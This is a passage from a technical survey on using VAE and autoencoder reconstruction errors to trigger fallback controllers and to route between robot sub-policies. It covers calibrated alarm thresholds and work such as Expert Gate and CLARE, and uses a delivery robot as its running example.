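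Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they reduce false alarms by requiring five VAEs to agree. This also reduces detection. If each VAE independently had a 95% chance of flagging a transition, all five would flag it only 77% of the time. The calibration can support a limit on false alarms, but the guarantee on detections needs an extra assumption about unfamiliar transitions.

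COTD ranked transitions well. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments: 1,000 with no change, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physics, such as stronger gravity or a heavier pole. They compared COTD with PEDM, which uses an ensemble of dynamics models; DEXTER, which extracts features from time series; and MC-DC and UBOOD, which are based on the policy's uncertainty. The table shows overall AUROCs.

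| Environment | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | MC-DC | UBOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar lander | 0.807 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.761 |
| Ant (a four-legged walker) | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.624 | 0.627 |
| Pendulum | 0.765 | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.607 | 0.753 |
| Cart and pole | 0.759 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.725 |

Each competing method's average leaves out the kinds of change it was not designed to detect, so these overall figures don't cover exactly the same tasks. On disturbed actions alone, DEXTER beat COTD in three of the four environments. UBOOD was better at finding rarely visited states of the pendulum, with an AUROC of 0.823 against 0.797. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee.

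Prashant and colleagues also note that a VAE trained to reconstruct the state two steps ahead detects changes more accurately, but later.

### Calibrating on faults

An engineer who has examples of what the detector should catch can set the alarm threshold from those instead. With 99 known faults, the engineer would set it at the fifth-lowest score. By the same ranking argument, a new fault of the same kind has a 5% chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. This limits missed faults but not false alarms.

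Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use this approach for a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests also include rain, snow and night. An autoencoder trained on the same images supplies the alarm score. A fault occurs when the estimated heading is wrong by more than 7 degrees or the estimated distance by more than 1.3 metres.

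The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Each time, it also plans a fallback that needs no camera and ends in a state where the aircraft can stay safely, in this case stopped on the runway. The ordinary plan and the fallback start with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft can still follow the fallback it has already planned.

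Planning the fallback in advance can restrict what the machine does before any alarm. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, and its fallback was to land. A controller that planned the landing only after the camera failed had to crash-land in the road. The Fallback-Safe controller slowed down on the near side until it found a plan that could land the drone safely on the far side. This test used a perfect alarm, so it shows the value of the planning alone, without the detector.

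For the aircraft, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 calibration runs and took the autoencoder's score at the first fault in each run that had one. If $m$ runs had faults, the chance of missing a new fault is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + d,$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk and $d$ measures how far the faults in operation differ from those in calibration. The last term is zero if the mix of weather stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect alarm, as they did here. In other conditions $d$ is generally unknown, and the bound may then guarantee very little.

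In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every risk level. With the limit at 5%, the false-alarm rate was close to zero. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed, and the rest stopped unnecessarily. A perception fault doesn't always lead to an accident, and Sinha and colleagues describe the autoencoder as an imperfect guide to failures.

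*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies the same idea to an electricity network. When the learned policy's uncertainty is too high, a conservative optimisation program takes over. The threshold comes from critical states in a held-out environment, so it controls the share of those states that the fallback covers.

### Fallbacks that keep working

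The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm disrupts the robot's work. If the delivery robot stopped for ten seconds at each of the 46 needless stops in the earlier example, it would lose nearly eight minutes an hour. Richter and Roy's robot kept driving under its safe baseline, so a false alarm mostly just slowed it down. Suppose the learned policy drives at 1.5 metres a second and the baseline at 1.0. If the detector wrongly hands control to the baseline 1% of the time, the average speed falls only to 1.495 metres a second. An engineer can use a much more sensitive alarm in that case.

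A fallback that keeps the robot moving can also collect training data. Richter and Roy's robot used its cautious behaviour to gather images safely in new places, and retraining on them could make those places familiar. The engineer would then have to recalibrate the threshold, because retraining changes the scores.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, propose a fallback that keeps optimising. Their learned policy sets 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. A VAE compresses each beam profile to three latent variables. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of this embedding from those of familiar profiles, which accounts for how widely the familiar embeddings spread in each direction. When the score exceeds a threshold, control passes to extremum seeking, which makes small changes to the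 magnet settings and follows those that improve the measured beam. Extremum seeking is slower than the learned policy but needs no model of the accelerator, and it starts from the settings the policy recommended.

When one magnet moved along the beamline, both the reconstruction error and the latent distance rose. Central familiar profiles had latent distances of roughly 2 to 4, compared with about 5 to 6 for profiles from the largest movements. Saxena and Scheinker model the familiar embeddings as a standard Gaussian, but they gave the KL term a weight of only 0.001, so the actual embeddings may spread differently. A threshold set from held-out profiles would be more reliable than one from the Gaussian formula. Saxena and Scheinker demonstrate the score but leave tests of the complete switching controller to future work.

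*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) bases the decision on a learned value estimate, a prediction of future reward that is trained alongside the policy. The wrapper also uses a separate trust level for the policy, equal to $\lambda^t p$ at step $t$, where $p$ is the initial trust and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. With $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, trust falls to 0.37 after 100 steps, or ten seconds at the delivery robot's frame rate, and to 0.002 after a minute. When $p$ and $\lambda$ are both close to 1, the wrapped system behaves much like the original policy for a limited time. In many cases, the combination earned more reward than either controller alone.

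This approach estimates whether the policy is making progress, which a VAE does not do. But the value estimate is learned from the same experience as the policy, and Fujimoto and colleagues showed that such estimates can be arbitrarily wrong where data are missing. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar state is safe, and an engineer might still want a VAE alarm as well.

### Giving control back

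Saxena and Scheinker's rule returns control as soon as the score falls below the threshold. If the score hovers there, the two controllers can alternate at every step. With a threshold of 0.020, for example, errors of 0.021, 0.019, 0.021 and 0.019 would switch the delivery robot's controller each time. Engineers can prevent this by using a lower threshold for the return and adding a waiting period. The robot might switch controllers when the error rises above 0.020 and switch back only after 20 frames in a row below 0.015. Because those frames are correlated, they are weaker evidence of safety than 20 independent ones.

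Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by never returning control within a run. Their guarantee covers the first fault, and they would need a more complex statistical analysis to allow a switch back. Waiting for a person is reasonable for an aircraft that has stopped on a runway in heavy rain, but a delivery robot that stopped and waited at every crowded noticeboard would need constant attention.

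A robot whose detector uses only camera frames can also get stuck after stopping. If it stops in front of the noticeboard, the score stays high because the noticeboard is still in view, so the robot never meets the condition for driving on. It needs a way to change its view, such as backing up under a cautious controller, and a limit on the number of attempts before it calls for help, as in InFeR's recovery routine.

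## Selecting a sub-policy by reconstruction loss

An alarm can take control away from a sub-policy, but it doesn't show which other sub-policy should take over. The delivery robot's router makes that choice with one autoencoder, variational or plain, for each of the corridor, car-park and lawn sub-policies. Each autoencoder has its own alarm threshold, and the router handles each new frame in three steps:

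1. Compute the frame's loss under every autoencoder.
2. If every loss is above its own threshold, call the fallback.
3. Otherwise, run the sub-policy whose autoencoder has the lowest loss.

Each autoencoder needs data only from its own setting, so the engineer can add a fourth sub-policy, say for a footbridge, without retraining the first three or even keeping their data. Much of the research on such routers therefore comes from continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another. A single network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it learned for the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

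### The lowest loss as Bayes' rule

Let $p(x \mid k)$ be the likelihood of frame $x$ in setting $k$, and $p(k)$ the probability of being in that setting before the frame arrives. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each setting once the frame is known:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}.$$

If all the priors $p(k)$ are equal, they cancel. Writing $L_k$ for the negative log-likelihood in setting $k$, the probability becomes

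$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

which is largest where the loss is lowest. Suppose the corridor, car-park and lawn VAEs give losses of 100, 102 and 110 nats. Relative to the first, the likelihoods are 1, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, so the corridor sub-policy drives. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, classify images by this rule, with one VAE per class and equal priors.

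The derivation makes several assumptions, any of which may be false for a given robot. Equal priors, for example, are wrong if the robot spends 90% of its time in the car park and 5% in each of the other two settings. With priors that match those proportions, the same three losses give the car park a probability of 0.71 and the corridor 0.29, which changes the choice from the corridor to the car park.

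The losses also have to be close to the true negative log-likelihoods, or at least wrong by the same amount. A VAE's loss is only an upper bound on this value. If the corridor VAE's loss of 100 is 1 nat too high and the car-park VAE's loss of 102 is 5 nats too high, the true values are 99 and 97, so the robot should use the car-park sub-policy. To reduce this problem, van de Ven and colleagues estimate each likelihood with 10,000 importance-weighted samples, which is far too slow for a robot that takes ten frames a second.

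Many routers compare squared errors instead of likelihoods. The lowest error matches the highest likelihood only if all decoders assume the same amount of pixel noise and the KL terms are similar or negligible. Van de Ven and colleagues meet the first condition by giving every decoder a noise variance of 1.

Bayes' rule also assumes that the frame comes from one of the known settings. The weights always add up to 1, and losses of 1,100, 1,102 and 1,110 nats give the same weights as before, even if the robot is at the top of a staircase. The weights can't trigger the fallback, so the router has to check the losses themselves.

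Even when the ranking is right, the weights are usually too extreme. If two VAEs have mean squared errors of 0.0120 and 0.0121 on a frame with 12,288 values, and their decoders assume a standard deviation of 0.1, their losses differ by 61 nats and the second VAE's weight is practically zero. The formula treats the errors of neighbouring pixels as independent evidence, which they aren't. Engineers can make the weights less extreme by dividing all losses by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the losses of 100, 102 and 110 give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The ranking stays the same, so the temperature matters only if the program uses the weights themselves.

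### Comparing losses from different autoencoders

Grass has more fine detail than a painted wall, so a lawn VAE will usually have higher errors on lawn frames than a corridor VAE has on corridor frames. Differences in network size and training also affect the errors. Comparing raw errors therefore favours whichever VAE has low errors on everything.

A common correction is to convert the error to a z-score by subtracting the mean of the errors on familiar frames and dividing by their standard deviation. The following figures are invented.

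| Sub-policy | Error on this frame | Familiar mean | Familiar standard deviation | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 4.0 |
| Car park | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Lawn | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 4.0 |

The raw rule picks the corridor sub-policy because the corridor VAE has the lowest error, 0.050. The normalised rule picks the car-park sub-policy, which is probably correct, because an error of 0.062 is ordinary for the car-park VAE, while 0.050 is far above the corridor VAE's normal range.

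Suppose another frame gives errors of 0.055, 0.100 and 0.085, with z-scores of 5.0, 4.0 and 4.5. If each VAE has a z-score limit of 3, the router rejects all three sub-policies and calls the fallback. Without limits, it would run the corridor sub-policy under the raw rule and the car-park sub-policy under the normalised one.

Erden, Gasmi and Faltings (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition*, combine the two rules. They give each autoencoder its own threshold, because typical errors varied a lot between their tasks, and then choose the lowest raw error among the autoencoders that accept the input. For the VAEs in the table, thresholds three standard deviations above the mean error would be 0.045, 0.090 and 0.070. Only the car-park VAE accepts the frame, so the combined rule agrees with the normalised one. The two can still disagree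 when several VAEs accept a frame. If the corridor and car-park errors were 0.044 and 0.058, both VAEs would accept it. The combined rule would pick the corridor, which has the lower raw error, but the normalised rule would pick the car park, whose z-score is −0.2 compared with 2.8 for the corridor.

Normalisation can also fail when a VAE's errors are widely spread, because almost any input then gets a low z-score. Suppose the lawn VAE's standard deviation were 0.030 instead of 0.010. An error of 0.080 would then have a z-score of only 1.3, lower than the 1.6 for a corridor error of 0.038, so the frame would be assigned to the lawn. Scoring each error by its Gaussian negative log-density, $z^2/2 + \ln \sigma$, penalises the wide spread and assigns the frame to the corridor again. This is still a rule of thumb and not a proper use of Bayes' rule, because it compares the densities of two different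 quantities. An engineer with held-out frames from all three settings can do better by modelling how the three errors vary together in each setting.

Standardising every autoencoder's input with the same statistics before training also makes their errors more comparable. If each autoencoder uses the statistics of its own training data, the same mistake counts differently in each. A difference of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the squared error where the standard deviation is 0.2, but 1.0 where it is 0.1. Aljundi (2019), in *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, therefore standardises the inputs to all the autoencoders with statistics from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. This removes one source of bias, but an autoencoder for detailed scenes may still have higher errors than one for plain scenes.

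### From modular control to Expert Gate

The idea of choosing a controller by how well its model fits is older than VAEs. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau used reconstruction error to choose among driving networks. In 1998 the neuroscientists Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed that the brain controls movement with pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts the result of a motor command, and the other supplies commands suited to the conditions in which those predictions hold.

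In *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Doya, Samejima and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm. Each module has a model that predicts the next state and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A softmax, the same formula as for $w_k$, converts the prediction errors into weights called responsibility signals. These weights determine how much each controller contributes to the action and how much each module learns from the result, so a module that already predicts well in some condition becomes more specialised in it. The tests included hunting in a grid world whose conditions changed over time and swinging up a pendulum whose physical properties varied.

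Because these modules predict states, they can distinguish conditions that look the same, which a router that uses single frames cannot do. Suppose a dry-grass module predicts that a command will move the robot 0.050 metres and a wet-grass module predicts 0.030 metres, both with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the robot moves 0.033 metres, the losses are 5.78 and 0.18 nats, and the wet-grass module gets a weight of 0.996.

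*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) applies the idea to large image networks. One motivating example is a drone that needs different models indoors, outdoors and in a forest. For each task, the method trains an expert network and a plain autoencoder whose code has 100 values. The autoencoders reconstruct features from AlexNet, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. For each test image, the program loads the expert whose autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error.

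With three tasks (recognising scenes, birds and flowers), the gate picked the right expert for 99.2% of test images. Average classification accuracy was 68.6%, practically the same as the 68.5% to 68.7% that experts achieved when Aljundi and colleagues always supplied the correct task. A single network fine-tuned on the tasks in sequence reached 58.2%.

They then added cars, aircraft and human actions. The gate chose correctly for 97.6% of images, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on data from all six tasks at once. A classifier that could keep only a limited number of examples needed about 2,000 per task to approach the gate's accuracy.

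Running every expert and keeping the most confident answer gave an average accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 67.3% with the gate. On human actions, the confidence-based method was only 8.2% accurate. The main argument for a separate router is that a network's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether it is the right network for the input.

The images the gate got wrong fell into three groups. Some contained objects from two tasks, such as a scene with people in it. Some were outliers in their own dataset, for example because only a small part of the object was visible. Others looked like images from another task. To deal with the first group, Aljundi and colleagues let every expert with a weight above 0.1 analyse the image. This affected 3.7% of images and raised the average accuracy by 0.9 points.

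In a test closer to driving, experts predicted the next three frames of video from highways, residential streets and a city. The average pixel error was 23.4 with the gate, 23.8 for one network trained on all three settings together and 31.1 for a network trained on them one after another. The advantage over joint training is small, so the main benefit is being able to add settings later without the old data.

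The six-task result shows that reconstruction errors can match a trained classifier on distinct kinds of image, but it provides little evidence about settings that overlap. Birds, cars and flowers are much easier to tell apart than two corridors in different buildings. The gate also selects an expert for every image, including images unlike any of its tasks.

### Detecting a change of environment

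In *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay* (2018), Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat used VAE errors to detect when an environment had changed. Their simulated agent moves around a room with obstacles and collects edible items. The two environments differ only in the color of the items, which are red in the first and green in the second.

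Instead of setting a threshold, they compare two batches of errors with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two groups have the same mean without assuming equal variances. The statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/N}},$$

where $\bar{e}_1$ and $\bar{e}_2$ are the batch means, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $N$ is the number of values in each batch. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a change. Over 5,000 repetitions, the test detected every real change and was correct 99.5% of the time when nothing had changed.

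Those figures depend on a lot of averaging. Each batch has ten values, and each value is the mean error over 20 episodes of up to 500 steps. One batch therefore covers up to 100,000 steps, which would take the delivery robot nearly three hours at ten frames a second. This averaging lets the test detect very small shifts. If the batch means were 0.0120 and 0.0130, each with a standard deviation of 0.0005, $|t|$ would be about 4.5 and the p-value below 0.001, although a threshold on single frames would hardly detect the difference. The test suits slow changes, such as a new floor covering, but takes too long to help a robot that has just rolled onto a lawn.

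After a change, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues update one VAE instead of selecting a sub-policy. They train it on new observations mixed with samples from the old VAE, so that it doesn't forget the first environment. Their test doesn't detect changes that the VAE can already reconstruct, such as one more obstacle of a known kind. They consider this an advantage because the VAE needs no update in that case, but a policy might still need one.

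Erden and colleagues' system uses autoencoder losses both to detect unfamiliar inputs and to select a policy. It scores a batch of observations with every stored autoencoder and retrieves the policy paired with the one that matches. If none matches, the system trains a new policy, then trains a new autoencoder on the observations gathered during that training. They fit a Gaussian to batch-average errors and set the threshold at the 90th percentile for Minigrid (a set of small grid worlds) and the 99th for Atari games. The higher percentile classifies more observations as familiar, although they call it stricter.

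In every run, the system learned exactly three policies for three tasks. The table shows the average reward across all three tasks after training on the third, scaled so that 1 is the best result the agent obtained.

| Tasks | Runs | One policy per recognised task | Single policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minigrid | 8 | 0.907 | 0.324 |
| Atari | 3 | 0.945 | 0.310 |

The single policy could play only the task it had learned last, which is why the scores were about a third. The comparison shows the benefit of keeping separate policies, but it is an easy test of the router because the Atari games, Breakout, Pong and BeamRider, look quite different. The system also chose a policy only at the start of each episode, on the assumption that the environment wouldn't change until the next one.

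### CLARE

CLARE is a recent version of the idea for robot arms. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, start with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Their model has about 200 million parameters. For new tasks they leave it unchanged and add adapters, small networks that run alongside selected layers. If $x$ is the input to a layer, its new output is

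$$M(x) = M_{\text{pre}}(x) + W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,x),$$

where $M_{\text{pre}}$ is the original layer, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the input, $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it again, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An adapter is therefore a correction to a shared policy and not a complete sub-policy.

Each of these layers also has a plain autoencoder for every task, which reconstructs the layer's input features rather than the camera image. While the robot arm is running, all of a layer's autoencoders reconstruct its current features, and the router activates the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the lowest error. The selection is separate for each layer, so the arm can combine adapters from different tasks.

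Before training on a new task, the program decides which layers need new adapters. It runs the task's demonstrations through the existing autoencoders and averages the z-scores for each autoencoder. If every average at a layer is above a threshold $\gamma$, the program adds an adapter there. Otherwise it reuses the adapter whose autoencoder reconstructs the task's features best. For example, with $\gamma = 2.5$, average z-scores of 3.1, 4.0 and 2.8 would add an adapter, while 3.1, 1.2 and 2.8 would not. If no layer qualifies for a new adapter, the program still adds one at the shallowest layer, because Römer and colleagues found that every task needs at least some new parameters.

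The layer gets a new autoencoder even when it reuses an old adapter. Without one, a later task could add an adapter whose autoencoder reconstructs the earlier task's features better. The router would then switch to the later adapter, and the layers above would receive features they were not trained on.

The simulated tests used LIBERO, a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, such as moving objects and opening drawers. Römer and colleagues pretrained the model on 90 tasks and then taught it ten more, one at a time, from each of three collections. After each new task, they tested the model 100 times on every task learned so far. The table gives the average success rate over these tests, followed by the average drop in success on older tasks, in percentage points.

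| Method | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLARE | 75.1%, drop 1.9 | 89.3%, drop 0.3 | 87.4%, drop 0.9 |
| Experience replay | 60.5%, drop 22.7 | 76.0%, drop 25.1 | 77.6%, drop 20.9 |
| DMPEL | 58%, drop 7 | 78%, drop 0 | 70%, drop 3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 22.4%, drop 74.7 | 26.7%, drop 95.3 | 27.7%, drop 94.6 |

Experience replay keeps old data and mixes it with new data. DMPEL trains its router and replays some of the router's past inputs and outputs. DMPEL's figures come from its own developers, so that comparison is less direct.

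CLARE learned new tasks less well than experience replay. Immediately after training on a task in LIBERO-Goal, its success rate averaged 89.7%, compared with 94.4% for experience replay. CLARE's advantage is that it retains what it has learned. Its old adapters and autoencoders never change, so learning a new task can harm performance on an old one only if the old task's features are sent to the wrong adapter. The small drops in performance on old tasks are therefore good evidence that this rarely happened or did little damage.

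The method also worked on a sequence of 40 tasks, where experience replay lost an average of 23 points on older tasks. Each test had only ten attempts. In a separate test on LIBERO-Long, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 and reduced success only slightly. Adapter placement had a larger effect on success, which averaged 75.1% with adapters where the model first processes its observations and 41.8% with adapters in the later layers that produce actions.

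Römer and colleagues taught a real robot arm five tasks in sequence: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, putting a moka pot on a stove, closing a drawer, and putting a Lego block in the drawer and closing it. Averaged over all stages, CLARE succeeded 63.3% of the time and experience replay 51.1%. These are the success rates after the fifth task, from ten attempts each.

| Task | CLARE | Experience replay |
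| --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl on plate | 90% | 60% |
| Stacking bowls | 60% | 50% |
| Moka pot | 30% | 10% |
| Closing drawer | 90% | 50% |
| Lego block | 50% | 30% |

A success rate measured over ten attempts can vary a lot by chance. CLARE's success rate with the moka pot went from 20% to 50% to 30% over three stages, although the adapter for that task stayed the same. Römer and colleagues also set $\gamma$ to 0 for the real arm, so these results don't test the rule for reusing adapters.

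CLARE's router lacks two safeguards. It compares raw errors, although Römer and colleagues normalise them when deciding whether to add an adapter, because the autoencoders learned from different data. The raw comparison evidently worked on these tasks, perhaps because autoencoders of the same design were reconstructing features from the same model. The router also always selects an adapter. Every test task was used in training, so the results don't show what the arm would do in an unfamiliar situation. An engineer could add the missing check by calculating the z-scores while the robot is running and calling the fallback when all of them are high.

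Selecting a sub-policy by reconstruction loss does not require a variational autoencoder (VAE). Kermiche (2026), in *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery*, compared plain autoencoders and VAEs as routers. On raw pixels, plain autoencoders with a narrow code chose correctly 96.1% of the time and VAEs 94.8%. On features from a pretrained network, the figures were 88.4% and 86.7%. The tests were small, but they give no reason to prefer a VAE for routing alone.

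### Trained gates and task labels

The usual alternative is to train the router as part of the policy. In *SAC-MoE* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for machines whose dynamics switch between modes, the router is a network that gives each expert sub-policy a probability. The method keeps the $k$ most probable experts, rescales their probabilities into weights that add up to 1, and blends their outputs using these weights. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $k = 2$, the first two experts get weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

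A trained gate can learn which differences matter for the action. It could ignore orange lamps and respond to a thin cable, whereas an autoencoder's loss depends mostly on whatever covers many pixels. But a gate has two weaknesses that the autoencoder router avoids. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, point out that a gate is itself a classifier, so it too forgets old tasks when tasks arrive one after another. The gate's probabilities also add up to 1 on any input, so it needs a separate detector to trigger the fallback.

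A lack of training labels can be another obstacle. If each input is labeled with the option that succeeded, inputs on which every option failed have no label. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found this problem in web agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites. The natural label for a task was the cheapest mode of operation that solved it, which left only 15 to 97 labels for six classes in each test condition. In four of the six conditions, there were too few labels to train a classifier.

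A router can do worse than always making the same choice. In the same study, a simple rule based on the task's wording identified tasks where a screenshot raised success by 22.5 points, compared with 0.65 points for the rest. Using the rule to decide when to supply a screenshot was still worse than always supplying one, because the screenshot did no harm on the other tasks. Similarly, if the delivery robot's car-park sub-policy drives nearly as well as the others in the corridor and on the lawn, running it everywhere may be better than risking a wrong choice.

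It is usually better to use a reliable task label when one is available. If a map and a position estimate establish that the robot is in the car park, it doesn't need to infer this from pixels. An uncertain position estimate can set the priors in Bayes' rule. Even with a label, the robot should compare the car-park VAE's loss with its threshold, because the label doesn't show that conditions are normal.

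### Overlapping settings

Routing is much harder when settings share the same kinds of image. Lee and colleagues divided the photographs in CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and those in CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. Each expert has a classifier and a VAE, and the VAEs together identify the task. Each expert's prior is the share of training examples assigned to it.

| Dataset | Tasks | Right expert chosen | Chance level | Classifier accuracy when the task is known |
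| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 48.2% | 20% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 31.1% | 5% | 55.2% |

The experts forgot hardly anything, but the VAEs sent most images to the wrong expert. Lee and colleagues call expert selection the main bottleneck of their method. The result fits the earlier evidence that a VAE's likelihood depends heavily on edges and flat areas, which photographs of birds and deer have in common.

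Expert Gate scored far higher, at 97.6% on six tasks, but its tasks were more distinct and it used pretrained features. The two results don't show which difference mattered more. Better models of the images may also help. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports promising results from separately trained modern image generators, though only in a small test on ten ImageNet classes.

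How much a wrong choice costs depends on the sub-policies. If the corridor and car-park sub-policies act alike in a covered walkway, it makes little difference which one drives. An engineer who finds that two settings are hard to tell apart can also merge them and train one sub-policy on both. To find such pairs, the engineer can use a measure of relatedness from *Expert Gate*:

$$\mathrm{Rel} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{new}}},$$

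where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the average errors of the old and new autoencoders on data from the new task. If a footbridge VAE has an average error of 0.020 on footbridge frames and the corridor VAE has 0.022, the relatedness is 0.9. Aljundi and colleagues used the measure to decide which old expert to start from when training a new one. Erden and colleagues tried starting from the best-matching policy too, but saw no significant benefit, possibly because their tasks had little in common.

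### The same view with a different task

No score based on frames alone can separate two tasks that look identical. At one corridor junction, the robot might have to turn left when delivering a parcel and right when returning to its charger. Each autoencoder gives the same loss in both cases, as would a perfect model of the images.

Erden and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that a new task comes with a visible change. They suggest adding the reward to the autoencoder's input and output, which they expect would reveal a change in what the agent should do. But a reward usually arrives only after the robot has acted, and a delivery robot at work may receive none.

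Supplying the goal directly is simpler. CLARE's model receives a written instruction as well as images, so the features at some layers can differ even when the images are the same. This is probably why it worked on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one scene and differ in what the arm must do. The delivery robot could pass "deliver" or "return" to its corridor sub-policy, or it could use the command to choose between two sub-policies and use the autoencoders only to check that the corridor looks normal.

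### Rapid switching

At the edge of the lawn, the car-park and lawn VAEs may have nearly equal losses, so small changes from frame to frame can switch the controller several times a second. Erden and colleagues avoid this by choosing a controller once per episode, but a robot that crosses from one surface to another has to choose while driving.

A margin and a waiting period help here, as they do when returning control from a fallback. A more systematic method is to apply Bayes' rule, using each frame's probabilities as the priors for the next after a small allowance for a change of setting. Suppose the robot stays in its current setting with a probability of 0.998 per frame and moves to each of the other two with a probability of 0.001. A new setting then starts about 6.9 nats behind the current one. If its loss is 2 nats lower on every frame, its sub-policy takes over on the fourth frame,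 or after 0.4 seconds. A single odd frame with a 2-nat advantage doesn't cause a switch. The losses must be on a sensible scale, because uncorrected pixel losses can differ by 61 nats, which would be enough to cause a switch after one frame.

Blending the sub-policies' actions can also make transitions smoother. Doya and colleagues combine controllers this way, as does *SAC-MoE*, and Kermiche blends classifier outputs when an input is on the boundary between tasks. Blending is risky if the sub-policies have different plans. If the car-park sub-policy steers 20 degrees left around a post and the lawn sub-policy steers 20 degrees right, averaging the two equally would steer the robot straight into the post.

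If a sub-policy has a memory of earlier frames, that memory is outdated when the sub-policy takes over after being idle for a minute. The robot can keep updating the memories of all its sub-policies, but then running only one of them saves less computation.

### Growing cost

Each new sub-policy adds another autoencoder that must score every frame. Three detectors like the one Yuhas and colleagues ran on a Raspberry Pi, run one after another, would take about 1.6 seconds, which is too slow to choose a sub-policy at the edge of a lawn. Sharing one feature extractor among the autoencoders avoids much of this computation. In CLARE's tests on a real robot arm, the adapters and routing together added less than 3 milliseconds, and each task increased graphics memory use by about 2%.

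A router can save memory if only the selected sub-policy has to be loaded. In *Expert Gate*, an expert takes about 220 megabytes and an autoencoder about 28. Six autoencoders and one expert therefore need 388 megabytes, compared with 1,320 for all six experts, although loading a different expert takes time. The saving disappears when the sub-policies are small. For CLARE's real arm, Römer and colleagues list about 7.1 million parameters for the autoencoders and 1.1 million for the adapters.

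Accuracy can also fall as the collection grows. Kermiche notes that a larger set of autoencoders covers more of the possible inputs, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to match one by accident. If each autoencoder independently accepted 5% of unfamiliar frames, three would let through 14% and twenty would let through 64%. Keeping the total at 5% with twenty autoencoders would require each to accept only about 0.26%, and thresholds that strict would also reject many more of the familiar frames. Kermiche suggests grouping similar tasks and searching only the most relevant group, which would reduce computation and accidental matches.

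## Using latent embeddings as the policy's input

A single policy that can drive in the corridor, in the car park and on the lawn needs no router. The delivery robot's engineer can try to train one by giving it the VAE's latent embedding instead of the camera image:

1. Train a VAE on frames from all three settings, without using actions or rewards.
2. Keep the encoder, either frozen or with weights that later training can still adjust.
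3. For each frame, pass the latent means to the policy, along with anything the camera doesn't show, such as wheel speed and the current command.
4. Train the policy by imitation or reinforcement learning as usual.

The means of the latent distribution are usually a better input than random samples from it. Suppose the policy turns the robot 10 degrees for each unit of a latent variable whose standard deviation is 0.5. Sampling would then make the turning angle for the same frame vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) reports better results with the means in a simulated car race.

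Sampling also disturbs training. Proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares how probable an action is before and after each update. If the codes are random, the true probability is an average over every code the encoder might have produced. *P3* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating this average from a single code adds variance and bias. Its method accounts for the whole latent distribution and reduced the training steps needed by more than 20%.

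### What compression removes

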